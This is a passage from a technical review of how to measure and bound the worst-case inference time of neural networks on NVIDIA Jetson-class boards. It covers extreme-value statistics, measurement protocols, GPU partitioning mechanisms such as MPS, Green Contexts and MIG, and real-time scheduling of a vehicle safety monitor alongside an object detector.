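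The estimate is safe only if the measurements include the worst time for each part. One part may leave the cache in a state that slows the next, so a part timed on its own can look too fast. The sum can also be too high, because the parts may never all hit their slowest cases together. *Machine Learning-based Hybrid Worst-Case Resource Analysis for Embedded Software and Neural Networks* (Huybrechts, 2022) divides a neural network into blocks and trains a model to predict an upper bound for each. Developers can then compare designs before they have the hardware, but they would still need to measure the finished monitor.

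### Extreme-value statistics

Probabilistic methods estimate a curve, the probabilistic WCET, instead of a single worst-case time. For any chosen time, the curve gives the largest probability that a run could exceed it. A designer picks an acceptable probability and reads the corresponding time off the curve. Cazorla and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁵ per run as an example of such a probability.

No one can observe an event that rare in testing, so developers extrapolate with extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. They first record execution times under realistic conditions and check that the times are independent and follow the same distribution. They keep only the extremes, either the longest time in each block of runs or all times above a threshold. They then fit a distribution to these extremes, check the fit and extend the fitted curve to rarer events.

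With a threshold u, the usual formula for the probability that an execution time T exceeds x is

P(T > x) = q [1 + ξ(x − u)/s]^(−1/ξ),

where q is the share of runs above the threshold and s sets the scale. The shape ξ matters most. If ξ is negative, execution times have a finite maximum. If it is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if it is positive, very long times are more common.

Suppose that 1% of runs take longer than 50 ms and that s is 2 ms. The time exceeded once in a million runs is 62 ms for ξ = −0.1, 68 ms for ξ = 0 and 80 ms for ξ = 0.1. A test of 10,000 runs leaves only 100 values above 50 ms, which gives the estimate of ξ a standard error of about 0.09, so it would be hard to tell the first two cases apart. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) warns that assuming one type of tail in advance can produce unsafe estimates.

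*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) applies the method to a radar system that estimates people's posture, using 10,000 frames per configuration. Every fitted ξ lay between −0.12 and −0.08, which suggests a finite maximum. The one-in-a-million times were 0.4 to 1.3 ms longer than a simpler estimate, the 99.9th percentile plus 5%, so the simpler estimate was slightly too low for that level of risk. The extrapolation reaches events a hundred times rarer than a sample of that size would normally contain. The paper presents the result as a measurement-based bound, not a proof.

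The assumptions of extreme value theory often fail. *Valid Application of EVT in Timing Analysis by Randomising Execution Time Measurements* (2017) points out that the theory is not guaranteed to apply to execution times in general. In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026), dependence between runs or a poor fit invalidated extrapolations, and the paper presents the results as diagnostics instead of timing estimates.

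If a board has a slow mode that never occurs during the test, the fitted curve does not account for it, however well the curve fits the measurements. The 2019 survey by Cazorla and colleagues listed no work on whether test runs represent real operation for unmodified commercial processors, the category that includes Jetson boards.

### Timing a Jetson from the outside

Most developers rely on software timestamps from the board they are testing. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, Swami and Chougule (2026) checked such timestamps on a Jetson Orin Nano with a logic analyser, which records voltage changes. Their program raised the voltage on an output pin just before each inference and lowered it just afterwards. In each session they ran MobileNetV2, an image classifier, 100 times, either on the GPU with TensorRT in FP16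 or on the CPU with ONNX Runtime.

The board and the analyser did not share a clock, so each session began with one long pulse as a synchronization marker. The analysis software matched the pulses after it, in order, with the times logged on the board. In the CPU sessions, the marker originally lasted 200 ms. Inference took about 80 to 250 ms, so the software treated some slow inferences as markers and matched other pulses with the wrong log entries.

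The summary statistics of the individual recordings did not show the error. It is especially harmful in worst-case studies because it affects the slowest runs. Swami and Chougule fixed it by lengthening the marker to 1,000 ms and treating only pulses above 800 ms as markers. In the 35 sessions with a complete external record, the two sets of times agreed to within the analyser's resolution.

| Processor and condition | Sessions | Average | Mean P99 | Longest |
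| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU, undisturbed | 5 | 1.23 ms | 1.28 ms | 3.92 ms |
| GPU, light memory pressure | 20 | 1.47 ms | 1.61 ms | 6.79 ms |
| CPU, undisturbed | 5 | 171.0 ms | 219.5 ms | 249.6 ms |
| CPU, light memory pressure | 5 | 177.5 ms | 209.3 ms | 265.4 ms |

On the undisturbed GPU, the longest run took three times the P99 latency. On the CPU, the times fell into three clusters: near 80 ms, between 120 and 160 ms, and between 190 and 220 ms. Under memory pressure, one of the five CPU sessions stayed close to 198 ms, with a standard deviation of 3.5 ms. The P99 latency averaged over the sessions went down slightly, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the change.

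Swami and Chougule also ran three GPU sessions while another program wrote heavily to storage. The software logged all 100 inferences in each session, but the analyser recorded only the marker in one, about 60 inferences in another and nothing in the last. They do not know why, though in the last session the fault may have been in the computer connected to the analyser. The software times may well have been correct, and there were only three sessions, so the result is a better reason to count the pulses in an external recording than to distrust software clocks.

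### A measurement protocol

These studies suggest the following procedure for a monitor on a Jetson.

1. Keep the compiled file that will run in the vehicle, and record its software versions and power mode with the results.
2. Fix the clock speeds for any comparison between networks. ResNet-18 averaged 3.93 ms in the compiler audit with automatic clock scaling and 2.75 ms at a fixed 1,033 MHz. Then repeat the test with the vehicle's own settings and frame rate, since a processor that slows down between frames may look faster in a continuous benchmark.
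3. Log the temperature and the actual clock speeds throughout. Prashanthi and colleagues ran the fan at full speed to stop the AGX Orin from overheating and slowing down. A board in a sealed case may not have that option, so the test should continue until the temperature levels off.
4. Run some inferences before recording any. In an early version of the logic-analyser experiment, the first GPU inference took 3.21 ms and later ones about 1.22 ms, so Swami and Chougule added ten warm-up runs. The vehicle's software should do the same before the vehicle moves, or the slow first run will happen on the road.
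5. Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. The CPU does not wait for the kernels it has queued, so a timer that stops straight away measures only the launch.
6. Time the full path from the camera frame to the braking command, as well as each stage. In the audit, ResNet-18 took 21.9 ms from reading the image to the final label. Inference accounted for 3.9 ms and preprocessing for about 15 ms.
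7. Include the inputs that create the most work, such as crowded streets, and run the vehicle's other software at the same time.
8. Save every time in order. Report the number of runs, the median, P99, P99.9 and the maximum, with a histogram for each session. In a session of 100 runs, P99 depends on only one or two values.

In their compiler audit, Shafi and colleagues report that VGG-16 took 0.228 ms when compiled with AutoScheduler, an open-source compiler, and 8.82 ms with TensorRT. Stopping the timer too early may explain the AutoScheduler figure, which is oddly low. VGG-16 has 138.4 million weights, which occupy 277 MB in FP16. Reading them once at the board's peak bandwidth of 137 GB/s would take 2.0 ms, nearly nine times the reported figure, and the GPU's cache is far too small to hold them. The audit recommends AutoScheduler partly for its speed, which needs to be measured again.

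### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a monitor finishes N runs without missing its deadline. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of an overrun, the chance of seeing no overruns is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the bound is about 3/N.

A thousand clean runs therefore still allow an overrun rate as high as 0.3%. At ten frames per second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about 108 overruns an hour. To show fewer than one overrun an hour, a developer needs about 108,000 clean runs, which take three hours at that frame rate. If one overrun occurs during the test, the bound for N runs rises from 3/N to about 4.74/N, and the same claim needs roughly 171,000 runs.

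When the test runs at the vehicle's own frame rate, the frame rate cancels out, and T hours without an overrun give an upper bound of 3/T overruns per hour. Showing fewer than one overrun in 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without an overrun, or 125 days on one board. The developer could divide the hours among several boards, provided they behave alike.

By the same reasoning, we can be 95% confident that no more than 3/N of future runs will take longer than the longest of N independent runs. The longest of the 2,000 GPU runs under memory pressure took 6.79 ms, so at most 0.15% of later runs under the same conditions should exceed that time. At ten frames per second, that could still be 54 runs an hour.

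Real runs are rarely independent. A hot board slows down for minutes at a time, and a crowded street affects many frames in a row. To check for this, a developer can calculate the correlation between each execution time and the next, then repeat the calculation on perhaps a thousand random shuffles of the same data. If the original correlation is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the runs are not independent. The check should also compare runs seconds and minutes apart, because heat builds up slowly.

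When overruns come in bursts, the developer can apply the formula to longer blocks of time, such as minutes. Three hours without an overrun contain 180 clean minutes, so the upper bound is 3/180, or one bad minute an hour. This bound is sound if what happens in one minute has little effect on the next, but it doesn't limit the number of overruns within a bad minute. At ten frames per second, all 600 answers in that minute could be late, leaving a car without its monitor for the whole minute. That is far more dangerous than 600 late frames spread over several days.

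Some conditions last for a whole session, like the CPU session that stayed near 198 ms, so the number of sessions matters more than the number of inferences. After five clean sessions, up to 45% of all sessions could still be bad, however many inferences each one contains. After 20 clean sessions, up to 14% could be. A developer with three hours for testing will usually learn more by restarting the board many times than by leaving it running.

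## How other programs slow a network down, and what partitioning prevents

A monitor that meets every deadline on an otherwise idle board may miss some once the object detector, camera driver and logging software are also running. Engineers use the term "interference" for the delay one program causes another through the hardware they share. Manufacturers publish so little about GPU timing that researchers have to study it by experiment, as Otterness complained in *Developing Real-Time GPU-Sharing Platforms for Artificial-Intelligence Applications* (2022).

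### What the programs compete for

When another program holds the CPU core that the monitor needs, the monitor's response time grows but its execution time does not. The other program may be part of the operating system. In its June release notes for Orin and Thor boards, NVIDIA (2026) warns that a background thread collecting random numbers from a security chip adds several hundred microseconds of latency to real-time work. Developers can disable the thread or confine it to a core that runs nothing urgent.

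Sharing caches makes the monitor's work take longer even when it never waits for a processor. Each SM on the GPU has a small cache of its own, and all the SMs share a larger one. When two programs run side by side, each pushes the other's data out of the cache, and more requests have to go to main memory. If both programs run on the same SM, one can slow down by up to 100 times, according to earlier experiments that Bakita and Anderson cite in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*.

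The CPU cores and the GPU also compete for main memory bandwidth. Reading VGG-16's 277 MB of FP16 weights takes at least 2.7 ms on an Orin Nano, and at least 5.4 ms if another program uses half the bandwidth. Layers with many weights and little arithmetic slow down the most, and a faster GPU clock hardly helps them. Even light memory pressure raised the average GPU time by 20% in Swami and Chougule's tests.

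Separate processes normally take turns on the GPU, however few SMs each one needs. Bakita and Anderson describe how the hardware goes through a list of processes, running each until its time slice ends (2 ms in their example) or it runs out of work. If a monitor needs 10 ms of GPU time and two other processes are always busy, it needs five slices and may wait 4 ms before each, so it can take 30 ms. It can take even longer if its next kernel isn't always ready, because a monitor with no kernels queued loses the rest of its slice. Time-slicing shows up as an execution time that jumps to a multiple of its normal value, depending on how many other processes are busy. It also wastes much of a large GPU. On a desktop RTX 2080 Ti, the object detector YOLOv2 occupied only 40% of the SMs on average.

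When a busy CPU launches kernels late, idle gaps appear between them, though each kernel takes its usual time. Reserving a core for the launching program does not fully solve this. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* describes a test of five image networks on a workstation with an RTX A6000 GPU. Each network ran 50,000 times, launched from a CPU core that no other program could use, while programs on the other cores wrote to disk and allocated memory. Four of the networks had a jitter of 1.05 to 2.15 ms. The fifth, EfficientNet-B0, had a median time of 0.83 ms but a jitter of 98 ms. The programs still shared the operating system, the GPU driver and the memory, which a reserved core does not isolate.

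All the processors on the chip also share one power limit. When the board approaches it, the clock slows and every kernel takes longer. A program can therefore delay the monitor without using its CPU core or SMs or accessing its data. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) saw the GPU clock of an Orin Nano drop suddenly to about half its maximum when two networks ran at once.

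To find out which kind of interference matters most, a developer can run the monitor alongside one synthetic load at a time. Three loads would cover most cases: a busy loop on the CPU, a program that copies large arrays, and a second process that runs a small GPU kernel endlessly. The developer can also log clock speeds to see whether power is involved.

### Three ways to divide the GPU

NVIDIA offers three mechanisms that let programs run on a GPU at the same time. These programs compete for the block schedulers (the circuits that assign work to the SMs), the compute units, the caches and the memory bandwidth, according to Elvinger, Strati and colleagues (2025). Each mechanism prevents competition for only some of these resources.

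| Mechanism | What it divides | What programs still share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Memory addresses; optionally, a cap on each program's share of the GPU | SMs, caches, memory bandwidth, GPU faults, power |
| Green Contexts | SMs and, optionally, the queues that hold waiting work | The large cache, memory bandwidth, power |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), on Thor | SMs, cache and memory bandwidth | Memory capacity, power |

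MPS combines several processes into what the GPU treats as one program, so their kernels can run at the same time. The developer can cap each process, for example at half the GPU. The cap does not reserve that portion for the process, and NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* states that kernels from different processes may still run on the same SM. Joining MPS can also reduce the GPU time processes receive. If three processes share the GPU equally and two of them join MPS, those two receive one turn between them, and their combined share falls from two-thirds to a half.

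MPS also removes the protection that separate processes normally have from each other's faults. If the object detector causes a fatal GPU fault, such as by reading outside its memory, every process under MPS on that GPU has to exit. None can rejoin until all of them have exited, which leaves the car without a detector or a monitor. Restarting only a frozen detector is also difficult. NVIDIA warns that killing a process with unfinished GPU work can hang the others, and Jetson chips do not support the safe way to end a single process.

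Green Contexts let a program set aside particular SMs for some of its kernels. NVIDIA's *Green Contexts* gives the example of a long kernel that would normally occupy the whole GPU. Confining that kernel to 80% of the SMs may make it slower, but an urgent kernel no longer has to wait for a free SM. On Orin, a partition needs at least four SMs and can grow in steps of two, according to Martín and colleagues. The Orin Nano has eight SMs, so it can only be split in half. On Thor, the minimum and the step are both eight, so a T5000 can have two partitions, with four SMs left over.

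Programs in separate SM partitions still share memory bandwidth. A developer who tried Green Contexts on a workstation GPU reported in the forum thread *Green Context SM Partitioning on RTX PRO 4000 Blackwell* that the larger partition took most of the bandwidth and starved the smaller one, which is the one a monitor would usually have. Developers should also check that their partitions run simultaneously. According to Bakita and Anderson, the GPU serves one process at a time unless MPS combines them, regardless of which SMs each process may use.

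MIG divides the GPU in hardware. On Thor it creates one partition of 12 SMs and another of 8, each with dedicated cache and memory bandwidth, according to NVIDIA. The smaller one is meant for robotics, control or safety-critical work. But the two partitions share a memory pool, so a detector that allocates too much can leave the monitor short of memory. NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)* includes a status listing that shows 6 SMs for the small partition, but the release notes confirm that the status tool gives incorrect output when MIG is on.

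### Which boards support what

| Board | MPS | Green Contexts | MIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jetson Nano | No | No | No |
| Orin boards | Yes, since CUDA 12.5 | Yes | No |
| Jetson T4000 (Thor) | Yes, since CUDA 13.0 | Yes, since CUDA 13.0 | No |
| Jetson T5000 (Thor) | Yes, since CUDA 13.0 | Yes, since CUDA 13.0 | Preview only |

Some older documentation for CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, says that Jetson boards do not support MPS. An NVIDIA employee repeated this in the thread *Jetson Orin with JetPack6.1 support MPS?* and then corrected it. The original Nano cannot run CUDA 12.5, as NVIDIA staff confirm in *GPU Isolation and MPS*, and it has only one SM, which cannot be divided. The Thor entries for MPS and Green Contexts come from NVIDIA's *What's New in CUDA Toolkit 13.0 for Jetson Thor*, and those for MIG come from the June release notes.

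Developers have reported problems with two MPS options on Jetson Orin boards, despite official support. *STATIC PARTITIONING FAILED WITH NVIDIA MPS ON JETSON ORIN NANO* reports that static partitioning, which gives each process its own SMs, would not start on that board. *GPU Isolation and MPS* reports that MPS priorities did not work as expected on Orin boards. NVIDIA describes these priorities as a performance hint and does not guarantee the order of execution.

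MIG on the T5000 was still a technology preview in August 2026, according to JetsonHacks' *JetPack 7.2.1 Released!* (2026). In *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a developer describes running two language models, one in each partition. If the program in the large partition started first, the one in the small partition hung while initialising the GPU, once for more than 15 minutes. Killing the hung program did not make the small partition usable again, and the developer had to delete and recreate both partitions. NVIDIA's staff could not reproduce the hang, but they kept the large partition busy with a matrix multiplication instead of a continuously running server.

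The same developer found that MIG, once switched off, would not switch on again without a reboot. Programs meant to use a partition then ran on the CPU with no error message. A monitor that did this could miss every deadline while appearing to work. It should check at start-up that its GPU partition is available, and not report "clear" if it isn't. Starting the monitor before the detector would avoid the reported hang, unless the monitor later had to restart on its own.

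### What half a GPU costs

Martín and colleagues tested all three mechanisms with six image classifiers: MobileNetV2, ResNet-18, two sizes of ConvNeXt and two vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32). They ran MPS and Green Contexts on Jetson Orin boards. They ran MIG on an A100, a data-centre GPU, because Orin does not support MIG. On the Jetsons they compiled the networks with TensorRT, and every inference processed a single image.

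They began by finding the highest rate at which each network, running alone, never missed its time slot. The search works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 inferences and average the five longest times. One divided by this average is the first estimate of the rate.
2. Run 1,000 inferences at that rate. If none overruns its slot, raise the rate and try again. If any does, lower it.
3. Once the search has a candidate, test it with three more batches of 1,000. If a single inference overruns, lower the rate and repeat.

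At 100 inferences per second, for example, each inference has 10 ms. The table shows the Orin Nano's rates in inferences per second, first with all eight SMs and then with a Green Context of four SMs.

| Network | 8 SMs | 4 SMs | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 134 | 79 | −41% |
| ResNet-18 | 127 | 70 | −45% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58 | 36 | −38% |
| ConvNeXt Base | 58 | 35 | −40% |
| ViT-L/32 | 42 | 24 | −43% |
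| ConvNeXt Large | 33 | 18 | −45% |

No network lost half its inference rate, because none fully used all eight SMs. Two copies of MobileNetV2, each on half the GPU, could in principle reach 158 inferences per second together, 18% more than one copy on the whole GPU. But the time slot for each inference grows from 7.5 to 12.7 ms for MobileNetV2 and from 30 to 56 ms for ConvNeXt Large. A monitor with a tight deadline may be better off with the whole GPU for a short time than with half of it permanently, if the software can guarantee its turn.

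Martín and colleagues write that the largest networks lost the most in relative terms, but ResNet-18, one of the smallest, lost as much as ConvNeXt Large. Calling the rates "stable" also overstates their certainty. By the 3/N rule, the overrun rate could still be as high as 0.1% after 3,000 validation runs without an overrun. For MobileNetV2, at 134 runs per second, that would be about eight overruns a minute.

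On the A100, ConvNeXt Large had the same highest rate, 52 per second, with three-sevenths of the GPU as with all of it, but its average throughput rose steadily with partition size. The highest rate depends on the slowest runs, so something outside the GPU, such as late kernel launches by the CPU, may have slowed those runs.

### Why isolation failed on the Orin Nano

Martín and colleagues tested isolation by running two copies of the same network. One copy always ran at its highest rate, while the other started at one inference per second and gradually sped up. If the partitions were perfectly isolated, the first copy would never miss its slot, however fast the second one ran.

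On the Orin Nano, Green Contexts did not provide this isolation. Small, medium and large networks all missed slots in much the same pattern, although a small network should leave more of the GPU free. The board's measurements suggest that the power limit was the cause. With both halves of the GPU busy, the board drew close to 20 W, which Martín and colleagues give as its limit in the fastest mode (NVIDIA's range for the module goes up to 25 W), and the GPU clock fell to about half its maximum. They had measured each partition's highest rate with the other half idle and the clock at full speed, which the board could not sustain with both halves busy.

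They repeated the test on an AGX Orin, again with four SMs per copy and with the clock fixed at 1.02 GHz, the Orin Nano's maximum. Isolation was now nearly ideal, even when they pushed the second copy beyond the rate it could sustain. This suggests power was the problem, but the AGX Orin also has twice the memory bandwidth, and half of its SMs were idle.

A further test, on the AGX Orin, is more convincing. Four copies with four SMs each occupied all 16 of the board's SMs. Its 204.8 GB/s of bandwidth works out to 12.8 GB/s per SM, the same as on the Orin Nano, so memory was about as scarce. The clock remained stable and the power stayed well below the limit. ConvNeXt Large missed far fewer slots with either Green Contexts or MPS than with ordinary time-slicing. ResNet-18 showed no interference with any of the three methods, because even four copies left much of the GPU unused.

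That is encouraging for small monitors, but in every test all the copies ran the same network. A car would run a small monitor alongside a much larger object detector, and ResNet-18 might not perform as well beside ConvNeXt Large. The tests also included no competing program designed to use up memory bandwidth, which Green Contexts do not protect.

An engineer who partitions a small board should therefore measure the monitor with every partition busy, at a clock speed the board can hold indefinitely. If two networks together exceed the power limit, lowering the clock in advance makes both slower but keeps their timing steady. Scheduling the networks so that they are never busy at the same time also keeps the power down.

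### Choosing the SMs directly

In 2025, Bakita and Anderson at the University of North Carolina examined how MPS works inside the GPU, found eight pitfalls for real-time software, and built a tool called nvtaskset that avoids several of them.

MPS caps can leave part of a GPU idle while tasks crowd together on the rest, because MPS limits how many pairs of SMs a process uses but does not choose which ones. Bakita and Anderson ran three tasks on a Titan V, a desktop GPU, with each task capped at 50%. The first lightly loaded half the GPU, and the second filled the other half. When the third arrived, the hardware placed it on the same half as the first. After the second task finished, its half stood idle, but the other two could not use the free SMs because each had already reached its cap. NVIDIA's documentation recommends caps that add up to more than 100%, the setting that led to this problem,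 and Bakita and Anderson want the advice removed.

With nvtaskset, the developer specifies which SMs a program may use. Every kernel reaches the GPU with a description of its work, and an undocumented field in that description lists the pairs of SMs that may run the kernel. The tool fills in this field just before the launch. It loads before NVIDIA's library, so it works with programs that the developer cannot modify or recompile. A command can also move a running program to other SMs, though kernels already launched stay where they are. In the three-task experiment, assigning the SMs explicitly let the third task finish a quarter of a second sooner.

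Bakita and Anderson then compared the mechanisms on an A100. They timed a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on 57% of the GPU while other programs ran on the remaining 43%. The split was uneven because MIG can only divide the A100 into sevenths.

- Beside a program that read memory at random, MPS was only slightly better than no partitioning at all. MIG protected the matrix multiplication best, and nvtaskset came close to it.
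- Beside a program that only calculated, nvtaskset had the best average and worst-case times, ahead of MIG.

The strong result against the memory-heavy program is unexpected, since nvtaskset does not divide memory bandwidth. Bakita and Anderson think lining up the partitions with the physical groups of SMs separated some of the smaller caches. MIG's weaker result in the other test came from lost capacity. Its partitions use multiples of seven pairs of SMs, and the A100 has 54 pairs, so five pairs always stay idle. Thor's two partitions use all 20 of its SMs, so it loses no capacity this way.

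If nvtaskset works as well on an Orin Nano, a developer could give a small monitor two SMs and leave six for the object detector, a split that Green Contexts do not allow. But Bakita and Anderson did not test a Jetson, where the CPU also competes for the GPU's memory. The tool runs on top of MPS, so one faulty program can crash the others. It also depends on an undocumented field that NVIDIA could change in any update. That dependence would be hard to defend in a safety case.

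### Taking the CPU out of the loop

Partitioning the GPU does not stop the CPU from launching work late. *GPU-resident Execution*, published in October 2026 by NVIDIA employees, addresses this by moving the whole processing loop onto the GPU. The CPU sets up the memory and launches the program once. A small kernel on the GPU then checks whether a new camera frame has arrived. If one has, the GPU runs the network and writes the result to the output. If not, the kernel sleeps briefly and checks again. The CPU takes no part in processing individual frames, so it is free for other work.

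The team's main demonstration is a camera connected to a screen, as in a surgical endoscope. The camera sends 60 frames per second at 1920 × 1080 pixels to a separate circuit board, which passes them to a network card. The computer is an IGX Orin, which is related to the Jetson boards but built for industrial use. To measure the delay from the LED to the screen, the circuit board lights an LED in front of the camera at the start of a frame, and a light sensor on the screen detects when the LED appears there. Both times come from the same clock. The table gives this delay.

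| Set-up | Average | Longest | Jitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPU in control, frames pass through CPU memory | 24 ms | 35 ms | 22 ms |
| CPU in control, frames go straight to GPU memory | 16.2 ms | 18.83 ms | 4.83 ms |
| GPU in control | 12.81 ms | 13.35 ms | 0.66 ms |

Sending the frames straight to GPU memory removed most of the jitter, and taking the CPU out of the loop reduced what remained from 4.83 to 0.66 ms. Software processing explains only part of this second reduction, because its jitter fell from 1.70 to 0.01 ms. The rest may come from the screen. The total reduction of 4.17 ms matches one refresh of the 240 Hz monitor, so a slightly late frame may sometimes have had to wait for the next refresh. A braking system has no screen and would probably gain less than 4.17 ms, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels only 12 cm.

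Preventing rare, long stalls would matter more in a car. When the team repeated the test with five image networks and busy CPU cores, launching from the GPU kept the jitter between 9 and 86 µs, and the 98 ms stall did not recur. A related test on IGX Thor, whose built-in GPU has 20 SMs like the Jetson T5000's, compared this method with a simpler one, in which a CPU core constantly checks whether the GPU has finished. Constant checking worked about as well as launching from the GPU for small matrix multiplications, but it did not remove the long delays for the image networks. It also keeps a CPU core permanently busy.

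Programs on the GPU still interfere with each other. When the team went from one loop to five on the A6000, the slowest times rose, even though each loop had four SMs to itself. With ten loops, the longest time was 405 µs, compared with 1,850 µs when the CPU launched the work from ten reserved cores. The method does not control the shared cache or memory bandwidth. It also requires fixed GPU clocks, and on a board like the Orin Nano the developer would have to set them low enough to stay within the power limit.

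The camera demonstration used a separate RTX 6000 Ada card instead of the IGX Orin's built-in GPU. The card has 142 SMs, almost nine times as many as the AGX Orin, and its own memory, which it does not share with the CPU. The camera also needs hardware that can write frames to GPU memory and signal their arrival there, whereas an ordinary Jetson camera delivers frames through a driver on the CPU. The team has built a display output but lists motor control over CAN, the network that links the control units in a car, as future work, so for now a monitor that ran entirely on the GPU would still need the CPU to pass its alarm to the brakes.

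## Scheduling several networks on one GPU

A small board may not have enough SMs to give every network its own partition, so the networks have to take turns. Zhang and Mueller point out in *curtSCHED* that a kernel, once started, runs to the end even if more urgent work arrives. A program that has queued a whole network normally loses control of the later kernels as well. A short, urgent monitor can therefore have to wait for a long detector.

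### A monitor that waits 70 ms to run for 20

Suppose a detector needs 70 ms of GPU time and a monitor needs 20 ms. Each has a new job every 100 ms, and the monitor's deadline is 80 ms. Utilization is 90%, so the GPU has enough capacity for both. But if the detector starts just before the monitor is ready, the monitor waits 70 ms and finishes after 90 ms, which is 10 ms late. Giving the monitor priority does not help, because the detector is already running.

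If the developer cuts the detector into seven pieces of 10 ms, and the software checks after each piece whether the monitor is waiting, the monitor waits at most 10 ms and finishes within 30 ms. The detector sometimes has to wait for the monitor, and finishes within 90 ms.

If the monitor and the detector process the same camera frame, the developer can run the monitor first every time. This works only if both are always ready at the same time. A monitor with its own camera, or with slower preprocessing than the detector, may become ready just after the detector has started.

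If the two networks run in separate processes, the GPU time-slices between them. With 2 ms slices and only the detector competing, the monitor answers within 40 ms, ignoring switching time, and so meets the deadline without extra software. With three other processes always busy, it would take up to 80 ms, and with four, up to 100 ms.

### The response-time bound

Three terms add up to the longest response time R of a job:

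R = B + H + C.

B is the blocking time, the length of the longest piece of lower-priority work that may already be running when the job arrives. H is the time taken by higher-priority work that runs ahead of the job, and C is the job's own execution time. The bound, B + H + C, is 10 + 0 + 20 = 30 ms for the monitor and 0 + 20 + 70 = 90 ms for the detector.

H is the awkward term, because the longer a job takes, the more higher-priority jobs can arrive in the meantime. Aromolo, Salamini and colleagues, in *Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoCs with Multi-Core DPUs*, use a standard analysis for work cut into pieces. It first finds the time s at which the job's last piece starts, since nothing can interrupt the job after that:

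s = B + (C − C_last) + Σ (⌊s/T_h⌋ + 1) C_h, and R = s + C_last.

The sum covers all higher-priority tasks, each with period T_h and execution time C_h. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Because s appears on both sides of the equation, the developer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until s stops changing. For the detector, s = 60 + 20 = 80 ms. The monitor's next job arrives at 100 ms, so s stays at 80 ms and R is 90 ms.

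If the monitor ran every 80 ms, utilization would rise to 95%. But a second monitor job would arrive at 80 ms, before the detector's last piece could start, and delay that piece until 100 ms. The detector would finish after 110 ms, missing its 100 ms deadline. Utilization below 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that every network will meet its deadline. When work from one period continues into the next, the full analysis also checks the later jobs and takes the longest response time.

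The bound holds under these assumptions:

- The developer knows a worst-case execution time for every piece, including launch delays, waiting for the GPU to finish, and interference from the rest of the board.
- Jobs of the same task never arrive closer together than the stated period. A camera driver that delivers two frames in quick succession breaks this rule.
- The GPU runs one piece at a time, always from the highest-priority job that is waiting.
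- A job does not pause between its pieces. If the CPU has work to do there, the developer has to count that time as part of a piece.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet on a Jetson, where most developers can only measure execution times. The proof that the schedule works covers only the times they enter, so it no longer holds if execution takes longer on the road.

### What the methods promise

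| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive access through a lock | No two programs' GPU operations overlap, but there is no deadline guarantee unless the queue for the lock has a suitable order | Often a large loss of throughput |
| Cutting networks at layer boundaries | A response-time bound, given worst-case times for the pieces | Extra time at each cut |
| Stream priorities | None, though urgent kernels usually start sooner | Little for the urgent network, more waiting for the others |
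| Reserved time budgets | A share of GPU time, given correct execution times | Reserved time may go unused |
| A smaller fallback network | An answer on time, if the fallback starts early enough and its own time has a bound | A second processor or spare GPU time, and lower accuracy |

### Locking the GPU

Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti built a GPU lock for the Jetson AGX Xavier (*COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU*, 2024). Their library intercepts every kernel launch and memory copy, and lets each one run only while its program holds the lock. The program needs no changes.

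The experiments compared three versions of the lock. The first adds commands to the GPU's queue to take the lock before each operation and release it afterwards. In the second, the CPU takes the lock, launches the operation and waits for it to finish. The third does this in a separate CPU thread so that the main program can continue. The table shows inferences per second for an industrial network used for drone detection and avoidance.

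| Version | One program alone | Each of two programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lock | 113 | 49 |
| Lock in the GPU's queue | 37 | 32 |
| CPU waits for each operation | 67 | 25 |
| Separate CPU thread | 84 | 26 |

The lock reduced throughput by 26% to 67% even when only one program was running. With two programs, combined throughput fell from 98 to between 50 and 64 inferences per second.

In return, two of the three locking methods shortened the worst delays. Without a lock, a kernel's slowest call took 1,200 times as long as its fastest. When the CPU waited for each operation, the ratio fell to about 200, the same as for one program running alone without a lock. It was 800 with the separate thread and still 1,200 with the lock in the GPU's queue. Fewer than 0.5% of calls took more than ten times as long as the fastest.

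Lesage and colleagues let Linux choose which waiting program gets the lock next, so their system puts no upper limit on how long an urgent monitor waits. The lock also covers only one operation at a time, so a monitor with 50 kernels might wait for a detector kernel 50 times. Holding the lock for a whole inference would remove most of the overhead but bring back the 70 ms wait.

### Cutting networks into pieces

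Aromolo and colleagues measured how much time the cuts add on an AMD board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the developer can configure. They gave it three accelerator cores and limited each to a third of the memory bandwidth. They timed every piece over 10,000 inferences, with traffic generators in place of the other two cores. All times in the table are the longest observed, in milliseconds.

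| Network | Uncut | Sum of four pieces | Longest piece | Full run in four pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 285.6 | 305.7 | 210.7 | 296.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 127.4 | 148.7 | 54.4 | 130.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 180.1 | 222.7 | 115.2 | 191.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.6 | 110.9 | 36.8 | 83.2 |
| SqueezeNet | 51.7 | 101.4 | 35.1 | 60.4 |

The analysis has to add the slowest times of the four pieces, because all four could occur in the same run. For SqueezeNet, this sum is almost twice the uncut time, although the slowest complete run took only 17% longer. The position of the cuts matters more than their number. One of ResNet-50's four pieces still takes 211 ms, so a monitor might have to wait for nearly three-quarters of the network to run.

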